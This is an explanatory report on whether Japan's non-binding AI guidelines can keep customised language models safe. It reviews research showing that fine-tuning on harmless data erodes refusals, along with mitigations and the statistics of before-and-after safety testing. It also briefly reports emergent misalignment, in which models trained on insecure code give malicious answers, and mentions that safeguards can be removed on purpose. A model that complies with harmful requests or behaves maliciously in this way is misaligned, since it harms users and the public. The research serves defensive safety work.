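# Can voluntary guidelines keep AI models safe when companies customise them? The case of Japan

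## Who customises AI models, and what keeping them safe would require

Most companies that use artificial intelligence take a general-purpose model from a developer such as Alibaba, Google, Meta or OpenAI and adapt it to their own work, or pay a contractor to do so. They may train it further on their own records, write instructions for it, or connect it to their documents and software. Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but adapting a model can weaken that training even when nobody intends it to. Japan's government has left this problem mostly to the companies, under official guidelines that carry no penalty. Whether such guidelines can work depends a good deal on how companies adapt models and which companies do it.

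### What the developer releases

An AI language model consists largely of numbers, often billions of them, called weights. The developer sets the weights by training, and they determine what text the model produces in response to the text it is given. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training (pre-training) exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why so few companies do it and so many adapt other companies' models.

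Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, and at that stage it will continue a recipe for poison about as readily as any other recipe. So the developer trains it again on much smaller sets of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are requests paired with good answers, and the good answer to a harmful request is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If raters consistently score refusals above explanations of how to build a bomb, the model's weights shift towards refusing.

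This process stores the tendency to refuse in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, not in a separate list of forbidden topics, so later training that changes the weights can change that tendency too. Developers who run a model as a service often add filters that block harmful requests or answers, but these are separate programs, and someone who downloads only the weights does not get them. Safeguards can also fail before anyone customises the model. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that sophisticated attackers could bypass them about half the time when given ten attempts.

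In this report, "base model" means the general-purpose model as its original developer released it, before another company customises it. Engineers often use the term more narrowly, for a model that has only been pre-trained.

### Ways of changing it

Customisation is any change that a later company makes to how a base model behaves. The lightest kind is a standing instruction, text that the company's software places before every user's message, for instance to keep the model to questions about car insurance. Getting the instruction right can still take a long time. CallCenter Japan (2026), a trade magazine, describes a company that uses Google's Gemini to improve its call transcripts and summaries. The company has run more than 500 trials of its instructions and is still adjusting them.

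With document retrieval, software searches the company's files for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input, so the model can answer from a manual that was not in its training data. NEC, the Japanese technology company, describes an insurer's assistant that uses this method to draft replies to enquiries from sales agencies, drawing on product and procedure manuals. A company can also connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a customer database or an email account, in which case a request that would previously have produced only bad text can result in a bad transaction.

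Unlike instructions, retrieval and tools, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Demand for it in Japan seems to be growing. One vendor told GENIAC, the economy ministry's support programme for generative AI, that many companies have tried document retrieval and want to go further, and that now is the time to consider models of their own.

Fine-tuning is further training of the base model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The training program feeds in an example, compares the model's output with the desired answer, nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the desired answer more probable, and repeats this many thousands of times. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory. A cheaper and very common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. A model stores its weights in large tables,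 or matrices. If W is one such table, LoRA leaves W as it is and learns two thin tables, B and A, whose product serves as a correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. The result, called an adapter, is a small file that works only with the base model. It can still change the model's behaviour a lot, because the correction applies every time the model produces a word. *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026), a Japanese study of technical standards for river works, used a variant called QLoRA, which also compresses the frozen weights, on a model with 8 billion weights.

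An ordinary corporate budget can also cover larger projects. *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs* (Okochi, Sim and Okada, 2026) describes how the Nomura Research Institute adapted two freely downloadable models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to Japanese finance. The institute first continued pre-training the models on Japanese financial text, then fine-tuned them on 1.44 million machine-written examples. Training took about 240 hours per model on one rented machine with eight chips. The OpenAI model's average score on a set of Japanese finance tests rose from 66.9 to 72.5.

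The team knew that specialised training can erode a model's general abilities, and mixed in topics from other fields to limit this. The results they report are finance scores, which don't measure how the model answers harmful requests. For Qwen, they also started from the version that had only been pre-trained, so any tendency to refuse such requests in the finished model had to come largely from the new data.

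### From the developer to the end user

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies a model that someone else built, and estimates that there are thousands of them, from individuals to multinationals. The two kinds that matter most here are fine-tuning vendors and integrators. Fine-tuning vendors fine-tune models for clients or sell models they have fine-tuned. Hitachi, for example, offers a service that fits general models to a client's line of work. Integrators build a model into a product, service or internal system, with or without fine-tuning it. The last person in the chain is the user, who types the question.

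In practice, two companies may both fine-tune the same model. In an interview published by GENIAC (2026), the office-equipment maker Ricoh and the insurer Sompo Japan describe a joint project on a model that reads insurance documents full of diagrams and flowcharts. Ricoh developed the model and fine-tuned it on real data from Sompo Japan. Ricoh's manager expects the insurer, which has strong engineers of its own, to fine-tune it further before using it. If the model gave a dangerous answer, the cause could lie in either company's training or in the way the two combined.

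Japanese developers often start from a foreign model. *JBE-QA* (2025), which tests models on the Japanese bar exam, includes a model that the Tokyo company ABEJA fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and the Swallow models, which extend Meta's Llama with Japanese data. Of the Japanese models it tests, only the LLM-jp series is built on a Japanese base model. The reason is mostly cost. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) reports that further training of an existing model can produce a strong Japanese one with far less computing than training from scratch. It also reports that two models made this way, one from ABEJA and one from the company ELYZA, had got worse at Japanese, which their makers had set out to improve. If developers can miss their main target, it is unsurprising that they sometimes damage properties they are not checking.

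Chains of customised models can also be long. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing them. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, some fine-tuned and others only compressed. About a third of the models on the site had no documentation page, and a derived model's page tended to be shorter than its parent's. A company that picks up a fourth-generation model may therefore have little idea what earlier customisers did to it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a patch to restore safety after fine-tuning, collected 2,688 derivatives among small models alone (those with one to two billion weights). These counts cover public models, so they would not normally include a model that a vendor fine-tunes privately for an insurer.

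How a customiser obtains a model matters as much as what it does with it. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model on its own machines and keeps the weights, and the customer pays to use the result. The developer can screen the examples, test the finished model, filter its inputs and outputs, and close the customer's account. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have got harmful training past such checks, but a second company can still check the customiser's work.

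An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and alter on their own hardware, without the developer or anyone else knowing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer cannot recall such a model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where nobody monitors it. Companies still have good reasons to prefer open-weight models. An insurer may not want its customers' calls on a foreign developer's servers, and Ricoh reports growing demand for models that run on a client's own premises. Williams and colleagues add that a customiser who holds the weights may be better placed to find and repair a fault than one who works through a developer's service. However, the customiser is also the only party certain to know that there is an altered model to check.

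### An invented example

Suppose a vendor in Tokyo downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on an insurer's call-centre transcripts. The insurer, acting as integrator, builds the fine-tuned model into the software its call-centre staff use. The transcripts are harmless records of clerks helping callers with questions about cover, excess payments and missing forms.

Before the fine-tuning, the model complies with 2 in 100 harmful test requests, such as one for help wording a false injury claim. Afterwards it complies with 12 in 100, though nobody intended the change. This example is hypothetical, but researchers have measured safety losses in real models after training on ordinary, harmless data.

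A measurable rise of this kind is called safety degradation. In the example, neither company has noticed it. The vendor tested only accuracy on insurance questions, which was what its client was paying for, and accuracy had improved. A safety test would show the figure of 12 in 100, but nobody has run one.

### Soft law and the four conditions

A government that wants the vendor to run that test can order it to through binding rules (hard law) or advise it to through soft law, which is official guidance that states what companies should do but attaches no legal penalty to ignoring it. Japan has relied mainly on soft law. *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) describes itself as "non-binding soft law". Japan's communications and economy ministries first issued the Guidelines in April 2024, and the current version dates from 31 March 2026. The ministries argue that legislation lags behind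 the technology and that detailed obligations might hold back innovation.

Japan's AI statute, the AI Promotion Act of May 2025, changes little for a vendor. It has 28 articles, of which in substance only one is addressed to companies, and it sets no penalties, according to *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter on Japan's AI legislation from the law firm One Asia Lawyers. In November 2026 the government outlined a bill that would impose binding duties on providers of the most capable AI.

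For guidelines to keep customised models safe, four things have to be true:

1. The guidelines tell the customiser what to do.
2. Somebody finds the degradation when it happens.
3. Carelessness costs a company more than care does.
4. The guidelines cover the companies that matter.

Without specific advice, even a willing vendor fails. If guidelines only told the Tokyo vendor to "ensure safety", it could still believe that its accuracy tests were enough. Had they advised it to put the same harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the results, it would have found the rise from 2 to 12.

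Even when an instruction is clear, someone must still check whether anyone followed it. The vendor could test the model, and so could the insurer if it had the skill and thought to do so. The original developer cannot test the fine-tuned version because it does not know that version exists.

Lost contracts could meet the third condition as well as a fine could. The Guidelines rely on this, and the ministries warn that a company may lose business if society judges its efforts insufficient. How strongly that threat deters carelessness depends on the chance of discovery. If taking care costs *c*, and carelessness has probability *p* of being discovered and would then cost *L*, a company that considers only money takes care when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. When *p* is close to zero, even a ruinous *L* gives the company little reason to take care.

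Some engineers would surely run the test without any such sum, out of habit or professional pride, and for them the first condition may be nearly sufficient. But the insurer cannot easily tell from outside whether it has hired that sort of vendor.

The Guidelines are addressed to every business that develops, provides or uses AI, but in practice they cover a company only if it knows of them and realises they apply to it. The companies that matter may be small. A vendor with twenty employees whose adapter is used by ten insurers has more influence on what policyholders are told than a big manufacturer that fine-tunes a model for its own engineers, and the vendor is probably less likely to have anyone whose job is to read ministry guidance.

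## How customisation weakens a model's safeguards

Most research on accidental damage from fine-tuning goes back to an October 2023 experiment. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used ordinary public data to fine-tune two models that had been trained to refuse harmful requests. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which outsiders could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat.

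The team measured the effect with 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. Another model, GPT-4, graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5. The training data contained nothing objectionable. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct consists of questions and answers about images. The team trained each model on a single pass through the data, using the officially recommended settings for Llama.

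| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The rate rose in all five cases, but more for some kinds of request than others. The weak areas consistently included malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. The false injury claim in the invented insurance example would count as fraud. People can also remove safeguards on purpose, which does more damage, but the accidental damage shown in the table is enough to concern a vendor with good intentions.

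Although their examples are harmless, the Alpaca and Dolly datasets may be unusually bad for safety because they consist of thousands of cases of doing what the user asks. A company's own records are narrower. Later researchers have tried narrower data, with mixed results.

### Why harmless examples do damage

If θ stands for the base model's weights and Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them, the training program minimises

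− Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where sᵢ is the standing instruction in example i, uᵢ is the user's message and aᵢ is the desired answer. The sum covers only the examples that the customiser supplies. Suppose they are all records of clerks helping callers. A change that makes the model slightly better at helping callers and much worse at refusing to help with fraud then counts as an improvement, because no example in the sum contains a refusal.

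That can't be the whole explanation. The transcripts contain no chemistry either, yet the model will probably keep most of its knowledge of chemistry. Something must make refusal more fragile than other things the model has learned.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, think the reason is that refusal depends on very few directions of change in the weights. For each of 100 harmful requests they calculated a gradient gᵢ, a list of how much the (log) probability of refusing would shift if each weight moved slightly. They then averaged the products of these lists into a matrix for each part of the model:

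F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The eigenvalues of F measure how sensitive refusal is to movement in different directions. If the largest accounts for much of their total, a small step in one direction can do a lot of harm. Among the 64 largest eigenvalues in each part of the model, the first accounted for 49 per cent of the total for refusals and 27 per cent for answers to science questions. In the next-to-last layer, one of the final stages of processing before the model chooses its next word, the figures were 72 and 22 per cent. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in the last layer had risen 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science answers.

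Refusal also depends heavily on how an answer begins. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, each based on the text so far, so an answer that opens with "I'm sorry" usually continues as a refusal, and one that opens with the first step of a procedure usually continues to the second. Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the opening, and *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) cites research suggesting that it mostly does this. Call-centre clerks go straight to helping, so training a model on their answers presumably makes it more likely to start by helping, whatever the request.

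Guo and colleagues tested this by starting the damaged models' answers with a fixed apology. They used two versions of Llama-3.1-8B that they had given extra safety training and then fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples. The apology cut the rate of harmful answers from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the version with more of the extra safety training, and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the version with less. Adding the apology changed no weights, so the models must still have had whatever they needed to refuse.

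The team found further support for this by measuring, layer by layer, which opening words a model favoured when given a harmful request. In the damaged model, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher. They also copied the internal state at the first word of the answer from the safe model into the damaged one. Copying the last layer's state restored 96.9 per cent of the preference for refusing, but such a high figure is not surprising, because that state almost determines the next word by itself. *DataShield* (2026), which proposes a way of filtering training data, similarly concludes that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the model able to recognise harm but makes it more compliant in general.

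An older and simpler description is forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when trained on new ones. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as an example. It reports that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B gave more harmful answers after training on school maths, on sorting texts by sentiment, and on code. If Guo and colleagues are right, "forgetting" is slightly misleading, because the model still has the skill but has stopped using it. This matters in practice because a skill the model still has should be easy to restore.

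The damage can also arrive late. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B while training it on 5,000 Dolly examples. They first worked out a direction V in which the weights move as a model becomes more harmful. At each step t they then measured how far the weights had travelled that way:

p(t) = ⟨θₜ − θ₀, V⟩

θ₀ is the starting point, and the brackets give the part of the movement along V. Early in training, p rose quickly from 0 to about 6, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. After that, p changed more slowly, but the score fell below 1. Movement along a corresponding "safe" direction stayed near zero throughout. A vendor who tested the model early in such a run and found a small drop in the score could easily and wrongly conclude that the rest of the training would have just as small an effect.

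### How much safety models lose

Guo and colleagues also report some of the most alarming recent figures. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the Alpaca dataset, either adjusting all the weights or using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and needs less computing power. The harmful-answer rate below is based on a benchmark from Qi's team. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

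| Training | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: harmful answers | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

The result in the second row deserves some suspicion. The team went through the 100 examples five times in batches of 20, making just 25 updates to the weights. But they used a high learning rate (the size of each update) and small batches, a combination that Qi and colleagues had already found makes the damage worse. The Llama model also lost more than 13 points on MMLU. After training on 5,000 examples with all its weights being updated, it scored barely better than chance, and surely no vendor would deliver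 such a model.

The last row is also worrying, because a vendor that tests only ordinary performance, like the one in the invented example, would see little wrong with the Llama model. LoRA training on 5,000 examples lowered its MMLU score by about three points, but its rate of harmful answers rose sevenfold. Qwen, a model of similar size, barely changed after the same training on the same data.

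Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, criticise experiments of this kind for using arbitrary settings, whereas a real customiser tries several and keeps the version that does the job best. The team, at Canada's National Research Council, did the same with four open-weight models of one to eight billion weights. They trained the models with LoRA on general instructions, school maths, science problems with worked reasoning, multiple-choice science and yes/no reading questions, then asked the customised models 1,840 harmful questions.

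They found much less damage. Before the training, 5.1 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were harmful. The figure was 6.9 per cent for the version that was best at maths, 3.6 for the best at science problems and 7.8 for the best at yes/no questions. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 27.0 per cent to 8.5 after maths training. Only the smallest model, with one billion weights, became less safe on average. Safety generally dipped during the first two passes through the data and recovered in later ones, for reasons the team could not explain. Qi and colleagues reported their main results after a single pass, which may be close to the point where safety is lowest.

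Two teams trained the same Llama model with the same method, but one reports 45 per cent harmful answers and the other between 4 and 8 per cent. They used different training data, test questions and automated judges, and any of these could explain part of the gap. Vishnubhotla and colleagues show that a model can look safer than its base model on one set of questions and less safe on another. I would not average the two results, and a vendor that had read only one of the papers would be badly informed about its own model.

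Laboratory experiments also do not show what happens to the models people actually publish. *Safety Direction Adapter*, from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, compared public fine-tuned models with their base models on a safety scale from 0 to 100. Eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower than their base model, and four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B scored 2.3 points lower. Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.7 points higher. Four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.4 points higher overall but 8.4 points lower on refusing to help with cyberattacks. These averages do not estimate how customisation by ordinary companies affects safety, because the researchers favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some that their makers had weakened on purpose.

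The averages hide large differences between models, even those built on the same base. A coding model built on Qwen3-1.7B lost 13.5 points on safety, while another, trained to operate other software, gained 18.5. But the second model also became far more likely to refuse harmless requests, losing 29.7 points on that measure. A safety score alone would miss this change, which probably made the model less useful.

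### Specialised and Japanese models

Many companies want their own models for medicine and law, where a bad answer can do real harm. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones and versions that the team adapted under controlled conditions. Harmless fine-tuning produced large changes in measured safety, and the same model often improved on one test and got worse on another. The team concludes that tests of the base model are a poor guide to the safety of models built from it.

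Gan and colleagues found weakened safety in models specialised for maths and code, but the medical model they tested, Google's MedGemma, remained well aligned. Google also made the general model that MedGemma is based on, and may have taken more care than a typical customiser could. There is less evidence for finance, the field in which the Nomura Research Institute trained its models. Gan and colleagues mention finance as a field where specialisation has weakened safeguards, but their own experiments cover maths, code and medicine.

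Research on Japanese-language models has mostly examined how to add safeguards, and less how customisation weakens them. *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1,800 Japanese questions that call for careful answers, each with a reference answer. People wrote the questions by hand, and 27 per cent involve something specific to Japanese culture, which suggests that a translated English set would miss a good deal. The team used part of the set to train LLM-jp-13B, a Japanese base model. When trained only on data meant to make it useful, the model gave harmful answers to 44.5 per cent of 336 test questions. Adding 1,464 safety examples reduced this to 27.4 per cent, and repeating those examples 16 times reduced it to 15.3 per cent. The model's score for general usefulness did not fall.

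This experiment compares ways of training a model that had no safeguards, so it cannot show how much a Japanese company's customisation would weaken existing ones. It is relevant to companies that start from a model that has only been pre-trained, as Nomura did with Qwen. Training such a model on useful data alone may leave it answering a large share of harmful questions.

勝又, 児玉 and 宮尾 report in *日本語大規模言語モデルの有用性と安全性の両立に向けたチューニング手法の検証* that a suitable combination of supervised fine-tuning and training on preferred answers made Japanese models safer. They add that work on the safety of these models lags behind work on their usefulness.

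Guo's and Vishnubhotla's teams both worked in English and say that fine-tuning could affect safety differently in other languages. A Tokyo vendor that trains on Japanese transcripts therefore cannot assume that either team's numbers apply to its model.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Besides removing refusals, fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Safety Direction Adapter* lists emergent misalignment among the known hazards of fine-tuning.

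Harmless call-centre records differ from the code in that experiment, which was deliberately insecure. But a company customising a model does not always know what is in its data. An insurer's archive might include calls in which clerks misled customers about their cover, and the insurer is unlikely to read every transcript in a large archive before training on it. The insecure-code experiment does not show whether flaws like these are enough to cause broad misbehaviour.

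### Preventing the damage, and what it costs

The cheapest precaution is to change the model more gently during training. Qi and colleagues found that smaller updates and larger batches generally did less damage, and in Guo's experiments LoRA prevented the early collapse in models with only their developer's safety training. Neither method costs extra. But LoRA's protection weakened as the data grew, as the Llama figure of 44.8 per cent shows. Commercial datasets can also be much larger than the 5,000 examples used there. Nomura's, for example, had 1.44 million.

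A customiser can also include training examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. Qi and colleagues added such examples to the Alpaca data they used to train GPT-3.5 Turbo. The harmfulness rate after training was 31.8 per cent without them, 21.8 per cent with 250, 19.7 per cent with 500 and 22.1 per cent with 1,000. The examples helped, but the rate stayed far above the 5.5 per cent measured before training, and 1,000 examples worked no better than 250.

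Guo and colleagues got much better results by adding the safety examples afterwards, in a separate round of training. Ten safety examples brought the harmful-answer rate back to zero in models damaged by 100 harmless examples, and 50 did the same for models damaged by 5,000. This fits their view that the model still has the ability to refuse. The order may explain why their result differs from Qi's, because nothing else competes with the safety examples in a final round. But the two studies also used different models. General test scores mostly held steady, except that one version of Llama lost 10.6 points on reading comprehension. A rate of zero could also mean that the repaired model refuses too much, which tests of knowledge and reading would not reveal.

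Further customisation can undo repairs to a model's safeguards. Guo's team gave some models extra safety training until they answered none of the harmful test requests. Fine-tuning all the models' weights on a hundred harmless examples then raised the share of harmful requests they answered to between 60 and 86 per cent. If Ricoh repaired its insurance model and Sompo Japan fine-tuned it again, the insurer could undo the repair without noticing. The last company to train the model therefore has to do the repair itself, or at least check whether the earlier repair survived.

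Another approach is to constrain the training itself. SafeLoRA compares a model's weights before and after the developer's safety training, treats the difference as the part to protect, and trims LoRA updates that stray too far from it. It needs no extra data, but it does need both versions of the model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested what it costs in performance:

| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA: accuracy | Harmful answers | SafeLoRA: accuracy | Harmful answers |
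|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 72.8% | 8.5% | 79.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

These are the most accurate versions under each method. On maths, SafeLoRA halved Llama's harmful answers while lowering its accuracy by less than a point, and it made Qwen3-4B both safer and more accurate. On science, it made both of the larger models less accurate and less safe. A vendor could choose the safest version instead of the most accurate one, but Llama's safest version scored 49.7 per cent on maths, hardly better than the 45.9 per cent it scored before any training.

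Some researchers instead try to find and remove the training examples that do the damage. DataShield filters out such examples, and Wang and colleagues score each example by whether the update it produces points more in the harmful direction than the safe one. Ordinary content filters miss these examples because they contain nothing offensive. Guo's experiments suggest a limit to this approach, at least for two earlier scoring methods. After the team trained Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that one method ranked as least dangerous, the model still gave harmful answers 52.7 per cent of the time. The figure was 66.7 per cent with the other method and 76.2 per cent with 100 examples chosen at random.

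Finally, a company can patch a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* computes a small correction from the base model once and applies it to any model built on that base. For the smallest models, computing the correction takes one or two minutes on a single chip. The patch raised the average safety of the eight Llama derivatives by 8.5 points, more than they had lost through fine-tuning, but made them slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Three of the eight got worse overall. On the 27-billion-weight models, the patch improved safety by 5.6 points, but it worsened the score for needless refusals by 7.6 points and lowered general ability by 2.5.

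Gan and colleagues use a second, safer model to steer the customised model while it is answering, without changing its weights. They report safety gains of up to 22.2 per cent without loss of specialised skill. But in a test of an earlier method of this type, guidance from a general Qwen model cut a specialised maths model's accuracy on school maths from 79.0 to 27.7 per cent, mostly because the guidance kept the maths model writing after it had already reached the right answer.

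Most of these measures cost little money. Guo's and Vishnubhotla's teams each ran their fine-tuning on a single high-end chip, and a vendor could take its safety examples from AnswerCarefully, a dataset built for anyone to use to make Japanese models safer. The bigger drawbacks are lost accuracy, needless refusals, and the staff time needed to find out which measure works on a particular model. A vendor has no reason to spend that time unless it suspects a problem.

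### Customisation that leaves the weights alone

Adding instructions, document retrieval or tools does not change a model's weights, so the mechanism described above does not apply. The model may still behave differently, because its answers depend on everything in its input.

Before any fine-tuning in Qi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful grade of answer to 5.5 per cent of the 330 requests in one part of the study, 4.5 per cent in another and 1.8 per cent in a third (roughly 18, 15 and 6 answers). The team attributes these differences to the standing instructions, which varied with the training data. The effect is small next to that of fine-tuning, but it required no change to the model's weights, and a company that rewrites its instructions hundreds of times has many chances to raise or lower the rate.

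Retrieval, which adds whole passages to the input, can also change how safe a model is, according to work by An and colleagues (2025) cited by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. Giving a model tools may make each failure more harmful even if the rate of harmful answers stays the same. Unlike with fine-tuning, a company can switch these kinds of customisation off and see whether the problem goes away.

### The most capable models

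None of these experiments shows whether harmless fine-tuning weakens today's most capable models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was among the leading commercial models in 2023 but is far behind now, and the largest model in the recent studies has 27 billion weights. Guo and colleagues say the question is still open for frontier models. The results also don't consistently show that larger models are sturdier. The smallest model fared worst in the Canadian tests, but the safety of Guo's eight-billion-weight Llama collapsed, and in the Japanese audit the 27-billion-weight group lost more safety than the eight-billion-weight group.

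This gap matters less for Japanese companies that fine-tune open-weight models than for the government's planned bill on the most capable AI. The Nomura and river-works models, for example, fall within the range of sizes that researchers have tested, while the evidence on accidental damage from fine-tuning is thinnest for the most capable models.

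## Who can find out that a customised model has become less safe

In the invented insurance example, nobody noticed that the model's compliance with harmful requests had risen from 2 in 100 to 12 in 100. The vendor could have tested for this in an afternoon, because it had both versions of the model on its own machines.

### A before-and-after test

The tester writes or borrows a set of harmful requests and gives them all to both the base model and the customised model. A person or another AI model marks each answer as harmful or not, preferably without knowing which model wrote it. The tester then compares the two models' rates of harmful answers. Everything else, including the standing instruction, has to stay the same, since Qi and colleagues' results suggest that changing the instruction alone can move the rate by a few percentage points.

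A customised model should be compared with the version that the developer trained to refuse harmful requests. The Nomura Research Institute, for example, would learn little from finding its Qwen model safer than the pre-trained version it started from, which had no such training. It also helps to include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, because otherwise a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

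How many requests the tester needs depends on the size of the change. A common standard in statistics allows a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and demands an 80 per cent chance of catching one that is. The number of requests per model is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates before and after customisation, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent. For the insurer's model, with rates of 0.02 and 0.12, n comes to 98. About 100 requests would do.

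Testing both models on the same requests makes the evidence stronger. Suppose the base model complies with 2 of the 100 requests, and the customised model complies with those 2 and 10 others. If fine-tuning had not affected the model's tendency to comply, each of those ten changes would have been equally likely to go from refusal to compliance or from compliance to refusal. The chance of all ten going in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 500.

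Rare failures are much harder to find. It takes about 2,900 requests per model to tell a failure rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent. The difference still matters for a product with many users, because 100,000 harmful requests a year would lead to 500 harmful answers instead of 100.

A model with a perfect score may also still comply with some harmful requests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A model that refuses all 100 test requests may therefore still comply with up to about 3 per cent of similar requests. Refusing all 330 requests in Qi's set would only put the rate below about 0.9 per cent.

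### How far to trust the result

The formula allows for chance in the choice of requests, but there are other sources of error. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open-weight models on the Dolly and Alpaca datasets. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details of the run. They tested the resulting models with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests.

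Fine-tuning made the models substantially more compliant in every case, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion weights complied with 73 per cent of the requests under one seed and 82 per cent under another. A vendor therefore has to test the model it will deliver. A good result from last quarter's model does not show that one retrained on this quarter's transcripts will do as well, even if the settings are the same.

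Scores also varied when the team tested a single model five times, and they generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for base models. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. When a user asked one of the fine-tuned Llama models to insult Asian students, it rebuked the user one time and wrote a racist attack another time. Repeating each request several times reduces this noise, but it can't make up for using too few different requests.

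Testers mostly use AI models to grade answers, because reading thousands of them is slow, and these graders also make mistakes. The one supplied with SORRY-Bench had 81 per cent agreement with human judgements when its makers tested it. If a grader caught 90 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless ones, a model whose true rate of harmful answers was p would appear to have a rate of 0.05 + 0.85p.

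| Change in the true rate | Requests per model, perfect grader | Requests per model, imperfect grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% to 16.1% (Llama-2 trained on Alpaca) | about 45 | about 90 |
| 2% to 12% (the invented insurer) | about 100 | about 210 |
| 5.1% to 6.9% (Llama-3.1-8B trained on maths) | about 2,700 | about 6,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.5% | about 2,900 | about 67,500 |

When the failure rate rises sharply, the grader's mistakes only double the amount of testing needed. For the rare failures in the last row, they multiply it by 23, because more than nine in ten flagged answers are false alarms. The practical remedy is to have a person read every answer the grader flags. With 2,900 requests, that means about 150 answers per model, which might take a day.

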